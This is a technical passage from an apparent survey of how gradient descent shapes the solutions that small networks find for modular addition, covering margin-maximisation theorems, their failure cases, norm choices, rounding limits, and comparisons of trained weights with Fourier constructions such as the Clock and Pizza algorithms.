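Without a penalty the weights grow forever, so only their direction can converge. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, follow a smoothed version of the margin. For a loss that adds up exp(−margin) over the examples, it is

log(1/L(θ)) / ‖θ‖^m

where m is the power with which the output scales, which is 3 for squared activation. Once the loss is low enough to guarantee perfect training accuracy, gradient flow never lowers this quantity. The loss then goes to zero, the norm goes to infinity, and the smoothed margin approaches the true margin at norm 1.

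They also prove that any limit of the direction is a KKT point of this problem: find the weights with the smallest ordinary norm that give every example a margin of at least 1. The exact solution has the largest margin for its norm. At a KKT point, the weight vector is a sum of the margins' gradients with nonnegative coefficients, and only examples with a margin of exactly 1 contribute. To first order, then, no small change reduces the norm without pushing some margin below 1. A small change may still reduce the norm at second order while keeping every margin at least 1, and a better solution may exist far away.

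The theorem's assumptions are mild. The output must scale as a fixed power of the weights, which rules out bias terms, and the loss must have an exponential tail, as cross-entropy does. The network must fit all its training examples at some point during training. For gradient descent with finite steps, the steps must also be small enough and the network smooth, which is true with squared activations but not with ReLU. Gromov trained with squared error, so the theorem doesn't apply to those runs.

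Lyu and Li left open whether the direction of the weights settles. They give a smooth function with the required scaling on which gradient flow circles forever. *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning* (Ji and Telgarsky, 2020) rules this out for networks made of standard layers by proving that the path of the weights, rescaled to norm 1, has finite length. The proof covers two-class problems and networks of any width, but it excludes biases and skip connections, which carry a layer's input past that layer. In the paper's experiment with DenseNet, an image classifier that has both, the margins still appeared to converge.

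### KKT points with too small a margin

*On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (Vardi, Shamir and Srebro, 2021) gives simple cases in which gradient flow converges to a KKT point that isn't even a local optimum. One case trains a two-layer diagonal network, in which each coefficient is the product of two weights, on a single input, (1, 2), with label 1. Both weights start at 1 for the first coefficient and at 0 for the second. The second pair stays at 0 because the gradient of each weight is proportional to the other weight in the pair.

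The flow therefore converges to the direction that uses only the first input. Scaled to a margin of 1, these weights have a squared norm of 2. Shifting a small amount ε of the score to the second input keeps the margin at 1 and lowers the squared norm to 2 − ε. Using the second input alone lowers it to 1, so training reaches only half the maximum margin.

Their other main example doesn't depend on weights that are exactly zero. A network with two ReLU neurons receives the inputs (1, ¼) and (−1, ¼), both with label 1. If the first neuron starts active on both inputs, with a positive output weight, and the second starts inactive on both, the second has no gradient and never changes. The first then has to fit both examples using only their small shared component. At a margin of 1, this gives a squared norm of 8, compared with 3.88 if each example had its own neuron.

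If the starting directions are uniformly random, about 0.6 per cent of runs start this way, including those with the two neurons swapped. As the two inputs approach opposite directions, the ratio of the norm that training finds to the best norm can grow without bound.

Vardi and colleagues also identify networks for which the KKT point has to be good:

| Network | What the KKT point must be |
|---|---|
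| Fully connected linear, any depth | Global optimum |
| Two-layer linear without shared weights, no hidden neuron's input weights vanish in the limit | Global optimum |
| Two-layer ReLU without shared weights, every neuron's total is nonzero on every example | Local optimum, perhaps not global |
| Two-layer ReLU, nonzero input weights only | Possibly not even a local optimum |
| Diagonal with three or more layers | Possibly not even a local optimum |

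Diagonal networks with three layers are the most relevant to modular addition, because their output also scales as the cube of the weights. They can miss the optimum from quite ordinary starts. Take the input (1, 2) again, and start the three weights of the first coefficient at 1 and those of the second at 0.4. Write z₁ and z₂ for their common values, and let s be the total of exp(−score) over time. Gradient flow on the exponential loss gives dz₁/ds = z₁² and dz₂/ds = 2z₂², so

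z₁ = 1/(1 − s)

z₂ = 1/(2.5 − 2s)

As s approaches 1, z₁ grows without limit while z₂ stops at 2. The weights converge to the direction that uses only the first input, although the second would give twice the margin. This happens whenever z₂ starts at a positive value below half of z₁. The limit is now a true local optimum, so a small disturbance wouldn't lead training to the better direction.

Competing frequencies within a neuron obey the same kind of equation. With one-hot inputs, every frequency is equally good for the neuron's average margin, so it does no harm if one takes an early lead. An early lead by one neuron over others can matter, because a maximum-margin network needs its neurons to balance one another.

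### Infinitely many neurons

Extra width removes some of these traps. In a wide ReLU network, for example, some neurons will almost certainly start active on only one of the two inputs. Chizat and Bach (2020), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks*, study networks in the limit of infinitely many neurons. They show that if the starting neurons cover every direction and training converges, the resulting network has the largest possible margin, even without a penalty.

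Their theorem covers two-class problems and losses with an exponential tail. They assume, without proof, that the distribution of neurons and the relative influence of the training examples both converge. The theorem also requires a smooth network, so for ReLU networks they have only a partial result under stronger assumptions. Training usually misses the optimum if all the neurons start with identical weights, because they then stay identical.

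Chizat and Bach note that their proof requires each neuron's output to scale as the square of its weights, as the noisy method of Wei and colleagues also does. The growth rates suggest why a cube would cause trouble. Suppose one neuron has length 1 and utility 0.5, and another has length 0.1 and utility 1, where utility measures how much a neuron's direction would reduce the remaining error. With squares, the relative growth rate is twice the utility, so the rates are 1 and 2, and the small neuron eventually overtakes the large one. With cubes, the rate is three times the product of length and utility, so the rates are 1.5 and 0.3, and the small neuron falls further behind even though its direction is better.

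Even where the theorem applies, it gives no rate of convergence. In one experiment with very large starting weights, a ReLU network first approached the maximum-margin solution of its lazy regime and only later the one that the theorem predicts.

### The norm in the theorem and the norm in training

The addition theorem uses the L2,3 norm, but ordinary weight decay and the KKT theorem for training without a penalty both use the L2 norm. The two norms favour different networks.

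Suppose a neuron of length 1 contributes 1 to the average margin. With squared activation, the contribution is proportional to the cube of the length. If we replace the neuron with two equal ones at the same L2 norm, each has length 1/√2, and together they contribute

2 × (1/√2)³ ≈ 0.71

At the same L2,3 norm, the cubed lengths must add up to 1, so each neuron contributes ½ and the total stays at 1. *Why Do You Grok?* uses another norm, L∞, the size of the largest single weight. When that norm is fixed, each of the two neurons can be as large as the original, so the total doubles.

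| Norm held fixed | One neuron | Two equal neurons | Eight equal neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.35 |
| L2,3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| L∞ | 1 | 2 | 8 |

The L2 norm favours a few large neurons, the L∞ norm favours using every available neuron, and the L2,3 norm favours neither. Modular addition still takes several neurons, but L2 penalises each additional one. It also penalises each additional frequency, because neurons at different frequencies can't cancel each other's unwanted terms.

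The choice of norm can have a large effect on which frequencies give the larger margin. For p = 71, compare two networks with six equal neurons per frequency, whose phases cancel all the unwanted terms. The large network uses all 35 frequencies and has 210 neurons, while the small one uses only frequencies 1, 5, 14, 17 and 25 and has 30 neurons. If each frequency adds 1 to the right answer's score, that score exceeds every other score by 35.5 in the large network and by at least 3.31 in the small one. At equal L2,3 norm, the small network has 65 per cent of the large one's margin, as one would expect from the addition theorem, but at equal L2 norm it has 1.7 times the large one's margin.

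So for p = 71, the networks that the addition theorem identifies as optimal are not optimal under ordinary weight decay, and we have no reason to expect every frequency to appear. This depends on the size of the table, since for p = 7 the same calculation favours all three frequencies over one or two.

This comparison doesn't identify the best network under L2. Morwani and colleagues explain that their method can still find the best neuron sizes under other norms, but that it then loses the freedom to divide the work among neurons, which their certificate requires. The mismatch is specific to squared activation, since L2 is already neutral about that division in ReLU networks.

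The choice of optimiser can also change the norm. Power and colleagues saw grokking with Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, and more clearly with AdamW, which adds weight decay. *Why Do You Grok?* describes a proof that AdamW, if it converges, reaches a KKT point of the problem of minimising the loss with a limit on the largest weight, which is why the paper studies the L∞ norm. It proves that weights with a small L∞ norm can solve modular addition, but its evidence that gradient descent finds such weights comes from experiments with an explicit L∞ penalty.

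### How slowly the margin grows

Even when the formulas give the correct limit, training may end far from it. For linear classifiers, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, prove that the direction of the weights converges to the maximum margin only logarithmically in the loss. For networks whose output scales as the cube of the weights, Lyu and Li's bounds imply that the norm of the weights grows like (log t)^(1/3), where t is training time. Doubling the norm requires log t to become eight times as large, so a network that reached some norm after 1,000 units of time would need about 10²⁴ units to double it.

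The two-layer diagonal network trained on (1, 2) shows what this can mean for the margin. Start the first pair of weights at 1 and the second pair at 0.1 instead of 0. The second pair grows faster, so gradient flow now converges to the global optimum. With s as before, the coefficients are exp(2s) and 0.01 exp(4s), which gives:

| Share of the maximum margin | Score | Value of s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.505 | 1.02 | 0 |
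| 0.75 | 300 | 2.3 |
| 0.90 | 3,600 | 3.0 |

The values of s are small, but s increases at the rate exp(−score), so reaching three quarters of the maximum margin takes about 10¹²⁷ units of time. The KKT point that uses only the first input is no longer the limit, but it still describes any feasible run better than the true limit does.

One remedy is to increase the step size as the loss falls. If the step size is proportional to 1/loss, s increases at a constant rate, and the network reaches 90 per cent of the maximum when s is only 3. Lyu and Li tested such a schedule on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. With a constant step size, their network's margin at norm 1 was about 0.00018 after 10,000 passes through the data. When they increased the step size as the loss fell, the margin reached about 0.0012. Morwani and colleagues doubled their step size ten times for the same reason. Their match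 with the predicted maximum therefore shows what training can reach with a suitable schedule, and an ordinary run might stop well short of it.

A penalty can also help training reach a larger margin sooner. Wei and colleagues trained two-layer networks on 200 artificial examples for 20,000 steps, with and without an L2 penalty, from the same large starting weights. Training error reached zero within 50 steps. Averaged over 20 trials, the networks with the penalty ended with larger margins and generalised better, while those without it stayed close to the lazy regime.

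### Rounding error

The theorems assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. To calculate cross-entropy, a program typically subtracts the highest score from all the scores, takes exponentials and adds them up. If the right answer has the highest score, it contributes 1 to the sum, and a wrong answer whose score is lower by q contributes exp(−q). Single precision, a common number format in training, keeps 24 binary digits. If exp(−q) is below 2⁻²⁴, or about 6 × 10⁻⁸, adding it to 1 gives exactly 1.

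Once q exceeds 16.6, the computed loss is exactly zero, and the part of the gradient that raises the right answer's score disappears. The part that lowers the wrong scores may survive, but it is so small that adding it to the weights may not change them. For a weight just below 1, any change smaller than about 3 × 10⁻⁸ has no effect. Training can therefore stop completely while the theorems still predict progress.

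The diagonal network above has reached only 0.56 of the maximum margin when the score reaches 16.6. Double precision, with 53 binary digits, raises the limit to a score of 36.7 and the share of the maximum margin to 0.60. Larger steps alone don't remove the problem, because they only bring the network to this limit sooner. In the MNIST run with growing steps, the loss fell below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰. The smallest positive number in double precision is about 5 × 10⁻³²⁴, so a program has to work with the logarithm of such a loss.

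A penalty can keep the network away from the limit by stopping its weights from growing. In the earlier example with γ = 0.02 and λ = 10⁻⁶, the penalised loss is lowest at a margin of about 9.9, well inside the range of single precision. But if λ is smaller than about 10⁻⁹, the minimum lies beyond a margin of 16.6. The theorem of Wei and colleagues requires λ to go to zero, so in single precision the computed loss becomes unreliable before λ reaches zero.

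## How closely trained weights match the formulas

No theorem guarantees that gradient descent reaches the networks that the formulas describe, but researchers can train a network and compare its weights with the formulas. For modular addition, their findings range from a match in about 95 per cent of cases to no match at all, partly because the studies compared different things.

### Building exact solutions from partial ones

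Nobody can check a trained network against Gromov's formula weight by weight, because the formula's phases are random and two networks built from it have different weights. *Composing Global Solutions to Reasoning Tasks via Algebraic Objects in Neural Nets* (Tian, 2024) avoids this problem with constructions that use only a few neurons at each frequency and cancel the unwanted terms exactly.

The network has the usual two layers and squared activation, and is trained on squared error. The weights, written as waves, affect the loss only through certain sums over neurons. Each term in these sums is the product of three Fourier coefficients, one from the output list and two from the input lists. The fit is perfect if the sums that produce the useful wave in a + b − c equal 1, after suitable scaling, and all the other sums equal 0. At a single frequency, these other sums correspond to the eight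 unwanted terms in the expansion of Gromov's neuron.

A partial solution is a small group of neurons that makes only some of the unwanted sums zero. Tian combines two partial solutions into a product by pairing every neuron in one group with every neuron in the other, multiplying their amplitudes and adding their phases. This also multiplies the sums, so an unwanted sum is zero for the product if it is zero for either factor.

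For example, write (φ, ψ) for a neuron's two input phases and let its output phase be φ + ψ. The three neurons (0°, 0°), (120°, 120°) and (240°, 240°) cancel everything except the terms in 2a − c and 2b − c, which no network with a shared input phase can cancel. The two neurons (0°, 0°) and (0°, 180°) cancel exactly those terms. The product has six neurons:

(0°, 0°), (120°, 120°), (240°, 240°), (0°, 180°), (120°, 300°), (240°, 60°)

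Together they cancel all eight unwanted terms. Tian calls this an order-6 solution. A network with six neurons at every frequency needs 3(p − 1) neurons in total.

An order-4 solution multiplies two pairs, which gives four neurons such as (0°, 0°), (90°, 270°), (0°, 270°) and (90°, 180°). These cancel seven of the eight terms. The eighth depends only on c, so it favours some answers whatever the inputs are. A group of six neurons at another frequency can remove this bias. The squared total in each neuron contains a constant, so adding the same extra wave to the output weights of all six shifts each answer's score by an amount that doesn't depend on the inputs, and has no other effect. A network with one group of six and groups of four everywhere else solves the task exactly with 2p neurons. For p = 127 that is 254, compared with 378 if every group has six.

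### The 95 per cent match

Tian trained networks of 512 neurons on 90 per cent of the addition table for p = 23, 71 and 127. Each of the five runs per setting made 10,000 passes through the data, using Adam with a step size of 0.01 and weight decay of 0.00005. Around 95 per cent of the resulting groups of four or six neurons could be factored into the predicted partial solutions.

This percentage is for groups at single frequencies. A network with p = 127 has 63 frequencies, so at that rate about three would fail to match.

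Among the groups that did factor, the types were as follows, in per cent:

| p | Groups of four | Ordinary groups of six | Groups of six that can cancel the bias | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 47 | 40 | 11 | 2 |
| 71 | 73 | 21 | 4 | 2 |
| 127 | 83 | 14 | 2 | 1 |

A mixed network needs at least one group of the bias-cancelling type. Multiplying the percentages by the number of frequencies gives an average of between 1.2 and 1.5 such groups per network at all three sizes. This supports the theory separately from the match rate, because the matching procedure handles one frequency at a time and cannot enforce a requirement on the whole network. Tian attributes most of the "other" groups to insufficient training and near misses of known constructions.

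The result depends on how much error counts as a match. Tian first discarded Fourier coefficients below a threshold, such as 0.05, and counted the neurons that remained at each frequency. For a group of six, a program then tried all 720 orderings of the neurons to find the best factorisation. It also tried reversing the signs of both input lists, since squaring gives the same result either way. After rescaling, a factor counted as a match if it differed from a construction, or from the construction's mirror image, by less than around 10 per cent of its size.

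If the error were spread evenly over the phases, each could be off by about six degrees within this limit. That is loose for a single phase, but a group of six has 36 amplitudes and phases, and the order-6 family leaves only five of them free, so an accidental match is very unlikely.

A smaller experiment tested the theory by changing the loss. With p = 7 and 20 neurons, training produced exactly six neurons at each of the three frequencies. Tian then removed the part of the loss that penalises the terms in 2a − c and 2b − c, among others. Without that part, the first partial solution above is enough by itself, and training produced three neurons per frequency.

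The algebra gives many more solutions than training finds. Some valid products never appeared in the trained networks. Others contain angles that can take any value, but training produced the values that make the group symmetrical far more often than others. Tian does not explain why.

Weight decay may explain why the groups are small. If a large solution is the product of a smaller solution and another group, a path of zero loss connects the two solutions, and the smaller one has the lower sum of squared weights. Weight decay therefore favours the smaller solution, but the path's existence does not prove that gradient descent will follow it.

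The argument also doesn't cover the solution that memorises the whole table, which takes p² neurons in Tian's version. For p = 23 that is 529, too many for the 512-neuron networks. A network of 1,024 neurons had enough for this solution, but its neurons still formed groups of four and six.

### Gromov's claim and a dissenting footnote

Gromov claims that plain gradient descent and AdamW both find approximately the weights in the cosine formula. The evidence comes from networks trained with squared error on about half of the table for p = 97. For each neuron, Gromov added the two input phases and subtracted the output phase, which gives 0 if the phases are aligned. The results clustered tightly around 0, and more tightly with AdamW than with gradient descent.

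Gromov used the inverse participation ratio, a quantity from physics, to measure how close each list of weights is to a single wave. He squared each frequency's share of the list's squared amplitude and added the results. A pure cosine scores 1. A list split equally between two frequencies scores 0.5, and one spread evenly over all 48 frequencies for p = 97 scores about 0.02. A perfectly regular list can still score well below 1. A square wave, for example, scores about two thirds.

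In Gromov's AdamW run, the average leveled off below the formula's value. Gromov describes the difference as noise and reports that more data and longer training reduce it.

Two later papers used the same measure. In *To grok or not to grok*, a network of 500 neurons learned addition modulo 97 from half of the table, with AdamW and a weight decay of 5. Most neurons had low scores before the network generalised and high scores afterwards. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* found the same shift for sums of four numbers modulo 11, in a network of 5,000 neurons, and for multiplication modulo 97, once the numbers were reordered by their exponents. Both papers describe the resemblance to the formula as qualitative.

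The measure ignores phases, so it can't detect alignment. The papers also score a neuron's three lists separately and average the results, so a neuron with pure waves at three different frequencies would score 1 even though it would contribute nothing useful to the sum.

A network can also generalise without high scores in all its neurons. One experiment in *To grok or not to grok* trained a network without weight decay on data in which 35 per cent of the labels were random. The network learned the random labels and still got nearly all held-out sums right. Its neurons split into a high-scoring group and a low-scoring group. When the low-scoring neurons were removed first, the network lost its memory of the random labels but remained accurate on held-out sums. Removing the high-scoring neurons first had the opposite effect. Such a network nearly always gives the same answers as the formula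 on held-out sums, but only some of its neurons resemble the formula's.

A footnote in *Why Do You Grok?* disputes Gromov's claim that gradient descent finds this solution: "this did not seem to be the case in our experience". The conference version has the same footnote. Neither version gives a supporting measurement or specifies which part of the formula failed to appear.

*Why Do You Grok?* also has a Fourier solution, so the dispute can't be over whether waves solve the task. Its training runs use the same architecture as Gromov's but differ in other ways. In one series, the network receives a, b and a candidate answer c, and has to output p if c is right and 0 otherwise. It trains on 2p^2.25 of the p³ possible triples, about 6 per cent for p = 113, with a penalty on the largest single weight.

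That penalty is a reason to expect something other than cosines. A neuron's contribution to the average margin changes linearly with each weight separately. If only the largest weight is limited, the best neuron can therefore have every weight at plus or minus the limit. For large p, a neuron made of square waves contributes twice as much as one made of cosines with the same height. This might explain the footnote, but one can't be sure without knowing which runs it refers to.

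These disagreements are partly about what "same" means. Tian tests whether the weights are the same, up to reordering, rescaling and the free angles. Gromov's measurements test whether the features are the same, since a formula with random phases can predict only the distribution of the weights. The footnote doesn't specify which sense it uses, but if it means the same weights, Gromov's own results are consistent with it, because the trained waves were less pure than the formula's and their phases were not independent.

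Another comparison comes from He and colleagues, who fitted cosines to the weights of their ReLU network. The main runs are:

| Work | Task and network | Share of data used for training | Optimiser and penalty | Measure and result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tian | p = 23, 71 and 127; 512 neurons, squared | 90% | Adam, weight decay 0.00005 | Distance from exact groups; about 95% match |
| Gromov | p = 97; squared | About 50% | Gradient descent without penalty; AdamW | Phases and periodicity; aligned, but waves less pure than the formula's |
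| *To grok or not to grok* | p = 97; 500 neurons, squared | 50% | AdamW, weight decay 5 | Periodicity; most neurons high |
| *Grokking Modular Polynomials* | Four numbers, p = 11; 5,000 neurons, fourth power | 50% | Adam, weight decay 5 | Periodicity; most neurons high |
| He and colleagues | p = 23; 512 neurons, ReLU | 100% | AdamW | Fitted cosines; almost perfect fit |
| *Why Do You Grok?* | Various p; squared | Varies | Gradient descent, small penalty on the largest weight | No measure given; formula not found |

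### Property by property

The evidence agrees best on phase alignment. Gromov found it with and without a penalty. When He and colleagues plotted each neuron's output phase against twice its input phase, the points lay on a straight line. Tian's exact groups have aligned phases by construction. But the margin theorem and the equations for small weights both predict alignment, so it does not favour either kind of account.

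Trained neurons also closely follow the rule of one frequency per neuron, at least in the networks that He and colleagues trained on the full table. But an exact solution in Tian's mixed networks has to break this rule, because the group of six that removes the bias has an extra wave in its output weights for every group of four. If one group does all the cancelling, the expansion of Gromov's neuron implies that each extra wave is about 0.7 times as high as the group's own. Those output weights would score low on periodicity even if training had reached an exact solution, so a low score doesn't always indicate noise.

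Amplitudes differ much more. He and colleagues found nearly equal amplitudes across all 512 neurons for p = 23. Tian used the same p and number of neurons, but the percentages above imply that only about 55 neurons were active at the end. Both networks add with single-frequency waves and aligned phases, but He and colleagues' network uses roughly nine times as many neurons to do so. Of the differences between the two experiments, the activation is the most likely cause, since ordinary weight decay favours a few large neurons with squared activation but not with ReLU. The active neurons in Tian's networks also vary in size. A group of four has to produce as strong a wave as a group of six, so its weights are about 14 per cent larger.

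The number of active neurons also affects how precisely their phases must be arranged. A network with 500 neurons and p = 97 has about ten neurons per frequency. With that many, random phases, as in Gromov's formula, typically leave an unwanted term at about a third of its uncancelled size. Gromov found that trained networks reach perfect accuracy at smaller widths than the formula does, because the optimiser can adjust the phases to cancel unwanted terms more completely. Tian's solutions show that this adjustment can work with groups of only four or six neurons.

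For p = 23, He and colleagues had about 47 neurons per frequency and found the neurons' phases spread nearly evenly over the circle. With that many neurons, random phases would already reduce an unwanted term to about 15 per cent. The even spread is therefore weak evidence that training arranged the phases.

### Which frequencies appear

He and colleagues found all 11 frequencies for p = 23, as the margin theorem requires, but this is weak evidence for the theorem because random assignment would almost certainly produce the same result. If each of the 512 neurons were assigned one of the 11 frequencies at random, the probability that at least one frequency would be missing is less than one in 10²⁰. In the experiment by Morwani and colleagues, with 500 neurons and 35 frequencies, it would be about one in 56,000.

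A trajectory account in which each neuron's starting weights determine its frequency therefore also predicts full coverage of the frequencies, even if training doesn't tend towards the maximum margin. Evidence for the endpoint account would have to come from the margin itself or from something random choice doesn't produce, such as a more even division of neurons among the frequencies.

The loss also affects how many frequencies a network needs. Under squared error, leaving out any one frequency adds 2/p to the error on every sum, so Tian's networks used every frequency despite their weight decay. Cross-entropy does not require every frequency, because a single one is enough to rank the right answer first.

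This helps to explain why a small transformer that had learned modular addition relied on only a few frequencies, as Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. The finding seems to conflict with the theorem but doesn't strictly contradict it, because the theorem doesn't cover transformers. Ordinary weight decay can also favour a few frequencies, even in a two-layer network.

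The transformer's waves resemble those in the theorem, but it uses only a few frequencies, while the theorem's network uses all of them. With so few, the wrong answers can't all receive the same score, so the two networks compute different functions even if both get every sum right. Networks seem to use waves, as the theorem predicts, even well outside its conditions, but they don't necessarily use every frequency.

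To test whether the norm is responsible, one could train the same network with cross-entropy under both norms and count the frequencies in each case. The network would have to be narrow, because a wide one would contain every frequency by chance.

### Frequencies in the weight updates

*Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning* (Xu, 2026) reports that the frequencies training selects are visible in the weight updates as well as in the finished network. The experiments used a two-layer transformer with about 290,000 weights, trained on half of the addition table for p = 97 with AdamW and a weight decay of 1.

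Xu took 20 consecutive updates to the attention weights at a time and found the few directions that accounted for most of the movement. In some runs, a clear gap in size, which Xu calls the spectral edge, separated these directions from the rest. By Xu's measure, the edge formed in all 12 runs that generalised late and in only one of 24 others.

To find out what a direction does, Xu took a network that had already generalised and moved its weights a short distance along that direction. For each pair (a, b), Xu recorded the squared size of the change in the network's internal state, averaged it over pairs with the same sum, and split the result into frequencies. The three leading directions peaked at frequencies 26, 26 and 25, which held 33, 16 and 40 per cent of each direction's total, respectively. An even spread would give each frequency about 2 per cent. These figures come from a single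 run.

Xu concludes that the same frequencies appear in the updates and in the final weights, but the paper gives no spectrum of its own networks' final weights. For the final weights, Xu relies on Nanda and colleagues, whom Xu credits with finding frequency 25 for addition modulo 97.

Matching frequencies in separately trained networks would mean little. Multiplying every number by the same nonzero constant modulo a prime leaves the addition table correct but changes every frequency. Random starting weights treat all numbers alike, so each frequency is equally likely to become dominant, and one network's dominant frequency can't be inferred from another's. For the same reason, 25 and 26 are no more closely related than any other two frequencies. Multiplying by 20, for instance, turns them into 15 and 35. Xu's description of the leading directions as sharing one frequency "≈ 25–26" therefore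 overstates their similarity.

The measurement also depends on the finished network, not just the update. If a trained network already represents its inputs with waves of frequency 26, changing its weights in almost any direction may change its internal state in a pattern with that frequency. Some of Xu's data suggest this, since one of the two smaller directions listed for comparison also peaked at 26. But the three leading directions were on average 1.6 times as concentrated on their peak frequencies as the smaller ones, so the updates probably contain some information of their own.

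Squaring the change can also create frequencies, because the square of a wave with frequency 13 has frequency 26. But squaring can't explain the peak at 26 in the first direction, because the main component of the change already peaked there before squaring, with 67 per cent of the total.

Showing that training selects a network's frequencies along the way would require comparing early updates with the final weights of the same run, over many runs. The neuron-by-neuron test in *Probability-Signature Dynamics* comes closer because it followed a single network from its initial to its final weights.

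## Whether different routes and architectures end at the same algorithm

If one endpoint formula describes trained networks in general, then a network's training route and architecture should have little effect on its solution. Several research groups have tested this, but they often disagree about whether two networks are the same, mainly because they compare different things.

### Training with and without a delay

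In *Grokking vs. Learning* (2025), Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues controlled the delay before generalisation by multiplying all the starting weights by a single factor, leaving the data, architecture and weight decay unchanged. Their network had 512 ReLU neurons and learned addition modulo 113 from 70 per cent of the addition table. They called a run grokking if the delay between fitting the training data and generalising was longer than the time taken to fit the data. Networks grokked when the factor was above about 0.4 and learned steadily when it was below.

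To compare features, they used the inverse participation ratio, as Gromov had. The average ratio was 0.43 with grokking and 0.53 without. They take a value near ½ to mean that a typical neuron holds the sine and cosine parts of one frequency, and they conclude that both routes lead to the same features. The measurement supports the weaker claim that most neurons concentrate on one frequency either way. It ignores phases and doesn't show whether the networks learned the same frequencies or gave the same scores.

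They did find a difference in how efficiently the networks store these features. They set the smallest weights in each layer to zero and tracked accuracy as they removed more. Among the grokking networks, the size of the starting weights made little difference. Among the others, networks that started with smaller weights could lose more of them but had a higher training loss. With ten times the weight decay, one setting let them remove 95 per cent of the weights for a 5 per cent drop in accuracy. Networks that started with weights twice as large needed about 32 per cent of their weights to stay at 95 per cent accuracy.

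The advantage disappeared when the number of examples per training step rose from 64 to 200, so it isn't a general advantage of learning without a delay.

In the most compressible networks, the average participation ratio fell almost tenfold, and Manning-Coe and colleagues suggest that the Fourier features were breaking down. A simpler explanation may be that the average counts every neuron equally, including any that weight decay has shrunk to almost nothing. Five per cent of the weights is equivalent to about 26 of the 512 neurons. If 26 neurons held clean waves and the rest held faint noise, the average would also fall about tenfold, even though the working neurons had not changed. Weighting the average by neuron size would help to determine which explanation is right.

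Their second task gave the network a clearer choice of features. It had to classify 16 × 16 grids of +1s and −1s, taken from a physical model of a magnet, as ordered or disordered. It could use the magnetisation, which is the sum of the entries, or the energy, which depends on how many neighbouring entries differ. The researchers chose the data to favour the energy, and the final neurons tracked it almost perfectly in most runs of both kinds. In three of the grokking runs, they tracked the magnetisation instead. So the route may affect which features the network learns when the data allow more than one useful choice.

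### The Clock and the Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, changed the architecture instead. They trained two small transformers to add modulo 59. One was a standard transformer, whose attention layer mixes information from the inputs in proportions that it calculates from the inputs themselves. The other kept these proportions fixed whatever the inputs were.

Both networks arrange the numbers on circles, one for each frequency they use. The standard transformer appeared to follow the procedure that Nanda and colleagues had described earlier, now known as the Clock. It adds the angles of the two inputs, which requires multiplying their coordinates, and gives answer c the score

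cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

The other transformer can't easily multiply its inputs. Zhong and colleagues found that it takes the midpoint between the two points on the circle, a procedure they call the Pizza.

On a twelve-hour clock, 9 + 5 and 1 + 1 both equal 2. The 9 is at 270 degrees and the 5 is at 150, so their midpoint is in the direction of 210 degrees, halfway between the centre and the edge. For 1 + 1, the midpoint is on the edge at 30 degrees. Both midpoints lie on the same line through the centre, and doubling either angle gives 60 degrees, the position of 2. But 10 and 4 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre, which can't be used to find the sum.

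The Pizza's score is therefore weaker for inputs that lie far apart on the circle:

|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

Gromov's network with one shared phase has almost the same formula, but its squared activation also squares the first factor. With ReLU, a very wide network gives the formula exactly if its aligned phases are spread evenly around the circle, because the sum over neurons becomes an integral that keeps only the doubled angle. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) studies how the neurons double the angle, a step that Zhong and colleagues had checked only by listing its outputs.

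If the two input phases vary independently, the same kind of integral gives the Clock's score formula. So a network without attention can produce the Clock's scores.

### How Zhong and colleagues told them apart

Zhong and colleagues used two main measures. Gradient symmetricity compares how a score responds to small changes in the representations of the two inputs, and equals 1 if the responses always point in the same direction. Distance irrelevance is the spread of the right answer's score among pairs with the same difference a − b, divided by the spread across all pairs. A low value means the score depends strongly on the difference, as in the Pizza algorithm.

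| Attention | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.99 | 0.17 | Pizza |
| Learned | 0.33 | 0.85 | Clock |

They also isolated single circles in the network with constant attention. The Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation in the resulting scores, and the Clock formula about 75 per cent. The Clock figure is high for the wrong algorithm because the two formulas have a correlation of about 0.9. The Clock formula would explain about 80 per cent of the variation even in a network that implemented the Pizza algorithm perfectly.

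This network got 32.8 per cent of the sums right with one circle and 91.4 per cent with three. Different circles fail on different sums, so combining them can correct errors. The standard transformer got every sum right with three circles.

Networks that mixed learned and constant attention switched fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock as the share of learned attention rose. Wider networks needed a larger share to switch.

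These results cover only networks that store their numbers on clean circles. 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers met the strict criterion for this, as did at most 12 per cent of those with two to four layers. Others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves. Some of the excluded networks may have had impure circles, but any claim about a universal solution has to account for them.

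### A single abstract algorithm

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that both architectures, along with ordinary networks without attention, carry out the same algorithm. They started from what they call a simple neuron. This is Gromov's neuron, with one frequency and aligned phases, except that the inputs may first pass through a learned representation.

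They fitted this form to networks with one to four layers. Neurons in the first layer matched it closely, and replacing them with the fitted waves usually left the accuracy at 100 per cent. Later layers of transformers also needed waves in a + b.

The algorithm is modelled on the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, a number between 0 and 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13 must be 10. Each remainder narrows the answer to a set of evenly spaced numbers, called a coset, and only 10 is in both sets.

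A wave can make a similar selection. For addition modulo 66, a wave of frequency 11 repeats every six numbers, so it has the same value at 0, 6 and 12. Modulo 67, its values at those numbers are nearly equal, at 1, 0.996 and 0.982. McCracken and colleagues call such a group of numbers an approximate coset. In their algorithm, each frequency narrows the answer to an approximate coset, and a few frequencies together identify the answer.

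They prove that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus n. If a network uses m random frequencies with equal strength, the right answer leads every other answer by more than δm with probability at least ρ, provided that

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For δ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, five frequencies are enough for n = 59 and nine for n = 5,900. In experiments, the number of frequencies also grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, in transformers and in networks without attention.

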